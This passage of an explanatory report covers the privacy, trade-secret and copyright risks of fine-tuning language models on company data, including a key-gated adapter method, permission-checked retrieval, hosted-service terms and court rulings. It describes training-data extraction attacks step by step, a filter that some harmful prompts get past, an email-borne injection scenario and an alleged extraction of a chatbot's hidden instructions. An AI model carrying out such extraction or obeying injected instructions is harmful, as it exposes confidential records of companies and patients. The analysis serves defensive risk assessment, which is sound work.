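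Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, propose unlocking the matrices with a secret token. Requests with the right token reach matrices trained on the full records, and all others reach matrices trained on, for example, redacted records. In their tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the software selected the correct matrices every time. The method does not address misuse by people who hold a valid token, and a stolen token works until the company replaces it. It also can't protect information that the redaction missed.

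### Checking permissions at the time of the question

If the records stay in a database, the software can check permissions each time someone asks a question. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, compared this with fine-tuning on scientific articles. They treated each author as an employee who could open only their own articles, and measured how well GPT-3 predicted an abstract from its first 10%. These are the perplexities on 50 abstracts from each collection:

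| Method | Elsevier journals | Open-access preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-3 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| A model for each group of co-authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Look-up limited to the co-authors' articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

Look-up did at least as well as separate models and needed only one model. However, the task favoured look-up, because the searchable articles included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. In the full Elsevier test, perplexity fell from 10.9 to 7.79 with that article available, but only to 9.71 without it. The experiment also provides little evidence about skills such as drafting contracts in a firm's style.

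Looking documents up in a database handles changes in access rights much better than fine-tuning does. When an employee moves to another team, the database can block their next request, whereas a fine-tuned model needs retraining. It would be sensible to fine-tune only on documents that all the model's users may read, and look up the rest.

The software must also check who will receive the answer. Bhatt and colleagues describe an assistant that helps Alice reply to an email from Bob. If it searches everything Alice can open, the reply may include a file that Bob isn't allowed to see. Bob could hide instructions in his email to make this happen, so the assistant should use only documents that both of them can read.

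### Extracting company data

The best evidence on technical company records comes from *CTIGuardian*, which covers reports on cyberattacks. These reports can contain staff email addresses, machines' network addresses and the versions of software a company has yet to update. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a public catalogue of software flaws. They then fine-tuned it for 14 epochs on 5,093 records to identify flaws from descriptions, and separately on 12,945 records to identify attack techniques.

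Their attacker has a redacted copy of the training text, as a member of a group of companies that pool their reports might. The researchers used the remaining text as prompts and generated up to 256 tokens from each. The table gives the share of sensitive items in the training data that appeared in the outputs, before and after the researchers added a protective filter that used GPT-4o mini:

| Item | Software flaws: before → after | Attack techniques: before → after |
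|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) addresses | 13.54% → 0% | 12.15% → 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% → 0% | 12.90% → 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% → 0% | 21.92% → 1.37% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% → 1.92% | 18.46% → 1.37% |
| Software versions | 19.35% → 6.67% | 20.43% → 5.38% |

The figures before protection probably overstate what fine-tuning added, because the researchers report no results for the base model or for unused records. The source reports were public, so Llama 2 may already have seen some of them. Port numbers are also easy to guess because a few are very common. The training loss covered only the answers, such as the name of an attack technique, while most of the sensitive details were probably in the descriptions.

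The filter is a second language model that refuses suspicious prompts and rewrites answers to remove sensitive details. In a sample of 1,000 prompts about software flaws, GPT-4o mini, used as the filter, let through 10.4% of the harmful ones, so the answers also need rewriting. Checking the prompt and rewriting the answer took an average of 2.28 seconds in total. The filter removes every sensitive item it detects, including an attacker's network address that a security analyst may need to block. Using GPT-4o mini also means sending the unfiltered answers to another company. A filter based on Mistral 7B, which a company could run itself, left up to 10.75% of the software versions exposed.

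For some companies the training set itself is the valuable asset, because a competitor who recovered thousands of expert questions and answers could train a rival model on them. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) first tested whether a model would reproduce its training answers when given the instructions. They fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a public set of instructions and answers, gave it 10,000 instructions and found that none of its answers exactly matched the originals.

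The model's output often diverged from the training answer early. If a training answer began with "def" and the model began with "Here's", everything after that differed. When the researchers supplied the training answer up to each point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. Much of that accuracy could come from general predictive ability rather than memorisation, as the researchers give no figure for answers outside the training data to compare it with.

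Their attack looks for places where the fine-tuned model may have chosen the wrong token. Wherever the chosen token has a probability below 0.8, the attack tries the second most likely token and continues from there, up to ten times. It does the same with a base model. It then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers, the one closest to the base model's and the one least like the fine-tuned model's other answers.

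Li and Wang tested this on 7-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned on samples of public code or mathematics data. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker had the full instruction, direct questions scored 0.651 for code and 0.390 for mathematics, and the attack raised these scores to 0.676 and 0.445. With only a quarter of the instruction's words, the attack scored 0.614 for code. The attack worked nearly as well when it used an unrelated base model for comparison, so keeping the base model's identity secret would give little protection.

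The attack improves only slightly on direct questions. Its high scores for code may partly reflect ordinary similarity between programs, since a competent model asked for a stopwatch program will write one that resembles other stopwatch programs. Running the attack on instructions left out of training, as a control, would show how much of the 0.676 is extraction. Attacks that used no knowledge of the data did far worse. When the researchers checked by hand, they found no real match among 10,000 outputs from each of two such methods.

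An attacker who wants a rival model may not need exact copies, because answers of similar quality can be enough. This makes copying a company's expertise easier than recovering its records. The attack requires token probabilities, but 13 of the 14 services Li and Wang surveyed provided them or planned to.

### Whether an extractable secret is still a secret

Under US law, information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions, which the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* lists for juries. The information must not be generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Information that an employee has memorised can qualify, so a secret should not lose protection just because it is in a model's weights instead of a file. A collection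 of public facts can also qualify, which matters for curated training sets.

Releasing a model puts the first two conditions at risk. In the earlier example, a pump's error code means a faulty seal. That fact is readily ascertainable if a public chatbot explains the code to anyone who asks, but the company has a much better argument that it is not if extracting it takes 30,000 attempts and a redacted copy of the service reports. The law sets no number of attempts, so a court would have to decide how much effort makes a fact no longer readily ascertainable.

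The company's precautions would also count, such as restricted access, contracts that forbid extraction, and an audit before release. If a company trains a model on its secret designs and publishes the weights without testing what the model reveals, it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. An audit that found leaks could also hurt the company if it released the model anyway.

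Even if the information is still secret, the owner normally has to show that someone obtained, disclosed or used it wrongfully. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage as improper means, but excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, explains that taking a product apart to learn how it works is acceptable even if trade secrets went into making it. Someone who downloads public weights and queries the model could argue that this is also reverse engineering. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive uses a similar three-part test and also treats studying or testing a publicly available product as lawful.

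The defence is weaker for someone who used a stolen login, lied to get an account or owed the company a duty of secrecy. A clear example is a former employee who prompts the model with documents they should have returned. It is less clear whether breaking a website's terms is enough to make the acquisition improper.

The number of queries may matter too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a robot to collect millions of quotes from a public insurance website could be improper, even though anyone could ask for a single quote. A company could compare this with hundreds of thousands of prompts designed to rebuild its training set.

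A closer example is a lawsuit that OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, brought against its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to get access and then used crafted prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Those instructions were in the prompt, not the model's weights. OpenEvidence based its complaint on both the false credentials and the prompts, so the case would not settle the legal position of someone who openly questions a public model.

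Many of a company's secrets also belong to other people. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its clients' contracts, the model may reveal one client's prices to another. Even if the prices are no longer a trade secret, the firm could have broken its duty of confidence.

### What a hosted service promises

Companies that fine-tune a model through a hosted service also have to trust the provider. Microsoft (2025) promises not to use customer data to train its foundation models. Under its terms for the Azure OpenAI service, a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer whose data was used to tune it, and the customer can delete it at any time. These promises do not prevent the customer's own users from extracting the data from the model.

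Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which uses an early version of Bhatt and colleagues' method, also addresses that problem. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning overview*, its tuned agents respect the permissions on the training documents and return only what a user may see. This protection can fail over time. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, written for the early-access version, the service copies the chosen documents and their permissions during tuning and does not update the copy. The agent's owner can also change who may use the agent later.

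Suppose a company tunes an agent on a project's files in May, and an engineer loses access to those files in June. The engineer can still query the model unless someone removes them from the agent's users. The company's retention rules and the software that stops sensitive files from leaving the company also do not apply to the copy of the files' contents in the model. Microsoft confirms that deleting the original document has no effect on the model.

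An administrator can remove the data by deleting the agent, which also deletes its model and the copied documents. Microsoft keeps data used for tuning for at most two years. Turning tuning off is less drastic, but the guide is inconsistent about whether this stops people from using existing agents. If an administrator suspects a leak, blocking the agent itself is therefore safer.

### Whether a model contains a copy

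Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it. A model that explains an error code in its own words may therefore reveal a trade secret without infringing copyright. Reciting a published manual may infringe copyright even though its contents are not secret. It is harder to decide whether the weights themselves are a copy of the text. If they are, storing or sharing the model may infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text.

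GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights stored them only as probabilities. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this covers copies made for analysis, not the lasting storage of whole lyrics. In July 2026, GEMA also won a ruling in Munich against Suno, whose software generates songs.

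The English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she found that this model was not a copy of the images, because it did not store them and never had. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026.

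The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, the model had reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the English judge had found that the model before her contained no copies. An English court that saw a fine-tuned model reproduce a manual might not consider itself bound by the reasoning in *Getty*.

Neither approach settles how easy extraction has to be. Cooper and colleagues' test of *The Da Vinci Code* showed that a model can memorise much more of a book than anyone could practically extract. A court's answer could therefore depend on whether it considers what the weights contain or what a user can get out of them.

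In the United States, the Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that a model's weights may count as a copy of protected text if the model has memorised a substantial amount of it. Whether that copy is lawful then depends largely on fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the model gave users infringing copies of their books, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that does.

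### Licensed journals, manuals and code

The GEMA, *Getty* and *Bartz* cases concern models trained on huge collections of text, music or images, much of it public. By contrast, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on 300 licensed treatment manuals is using a small dataset and repeating it several times during training, which makes memorisation more likely. The hospital also knows exactly whose work it is using, so ignorance would be a poor excuse.

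In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a research tool. In February 2025, a US judge ruled that this was not fair use, partly because the tool competed with Westlaw. Ross's tool did not generate text, and Ross appealed, but the decision suggests that a company takes a greater risk if its model replaces the product it was trained on. A hospital could face that argument if its staff stop paying for a medical reference work because the model recites it.

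The licence matters at least as much as these cases. A journal subscription that lets doctors read articles may forbid copying them in bulk or using them with AI. Training on the articles would then break the hospital's contract even if copyright law allowed it. A licence that permits internal training may not let the hospital give the weights to a partner, and if the weights contain a copy of an article, sharing them also distributes that copy. The hospital should also test the model for text that was not in the hospital's training data, because fine-tuning can bring out passages of books that the base model had already learned.

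With code, the risk depends on whether the company distributes the model. Many open-source licences let a company use code privately, but require it to pass on copyright notices or its own source code when it distributes a program containing that code. A company that keeps its coding model in-house may never have to meet those requirements. If it sells the model, it is unclear whether the weights count as a distributed copy, but a long passage of licensed code in the model's output would be much easier to recognise as one.

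### Who can license clinical notes

Patients have privacy rights in their records but do not usually own the copyright. In the United Kingdom and the United States, copyright in a note written by an employed doctor generally belongs to the employer. Doctors who work at a hospital as independent contractors may keep the copyright in their notes unless they have agreed otherwise in a contract. Copyright also protects a note only if it is original. An account of a patient's fall in the doctor's own words would probably qualify, but "No known drug allergies" would not.

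Clinical notes can also contain text whose copyright belongs to others. Doctors sometimes paste in questionnaires that publishers charge to use, and American billing records use codes and descriptions licensed by the American Medical Association. A hospital that sells access to its notes or its model cannot grant rights to this material without the owners' permission. A model is especially likely to memorise such text because it appears in the same form in thousands of records.

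European law gives a separate right to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that investment in creating the data does not count. A disease registry that collects and checks records from 50 hospitals therefore has a stronger claim than a hospital whose notes are a by-product of treating patients. US law has no such right, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the effort of collecting facts does not entitle the collector to copyright, so American hospitals rely mainly on contracts to control their data.

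These contracts can also cover models. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC records, tells researchers to treat models trained on them as sensitive and to share them only under the same terms as the data. A hospital could copy this rule and also require partners to delete the weights when the agreement ends. Even if the hospital owned the notes, it could not license them freely, because privacy law would still apply. Under HIPAA, for example, a hospital generally needs a patient's authorisation before it can sell their identifiable health information.
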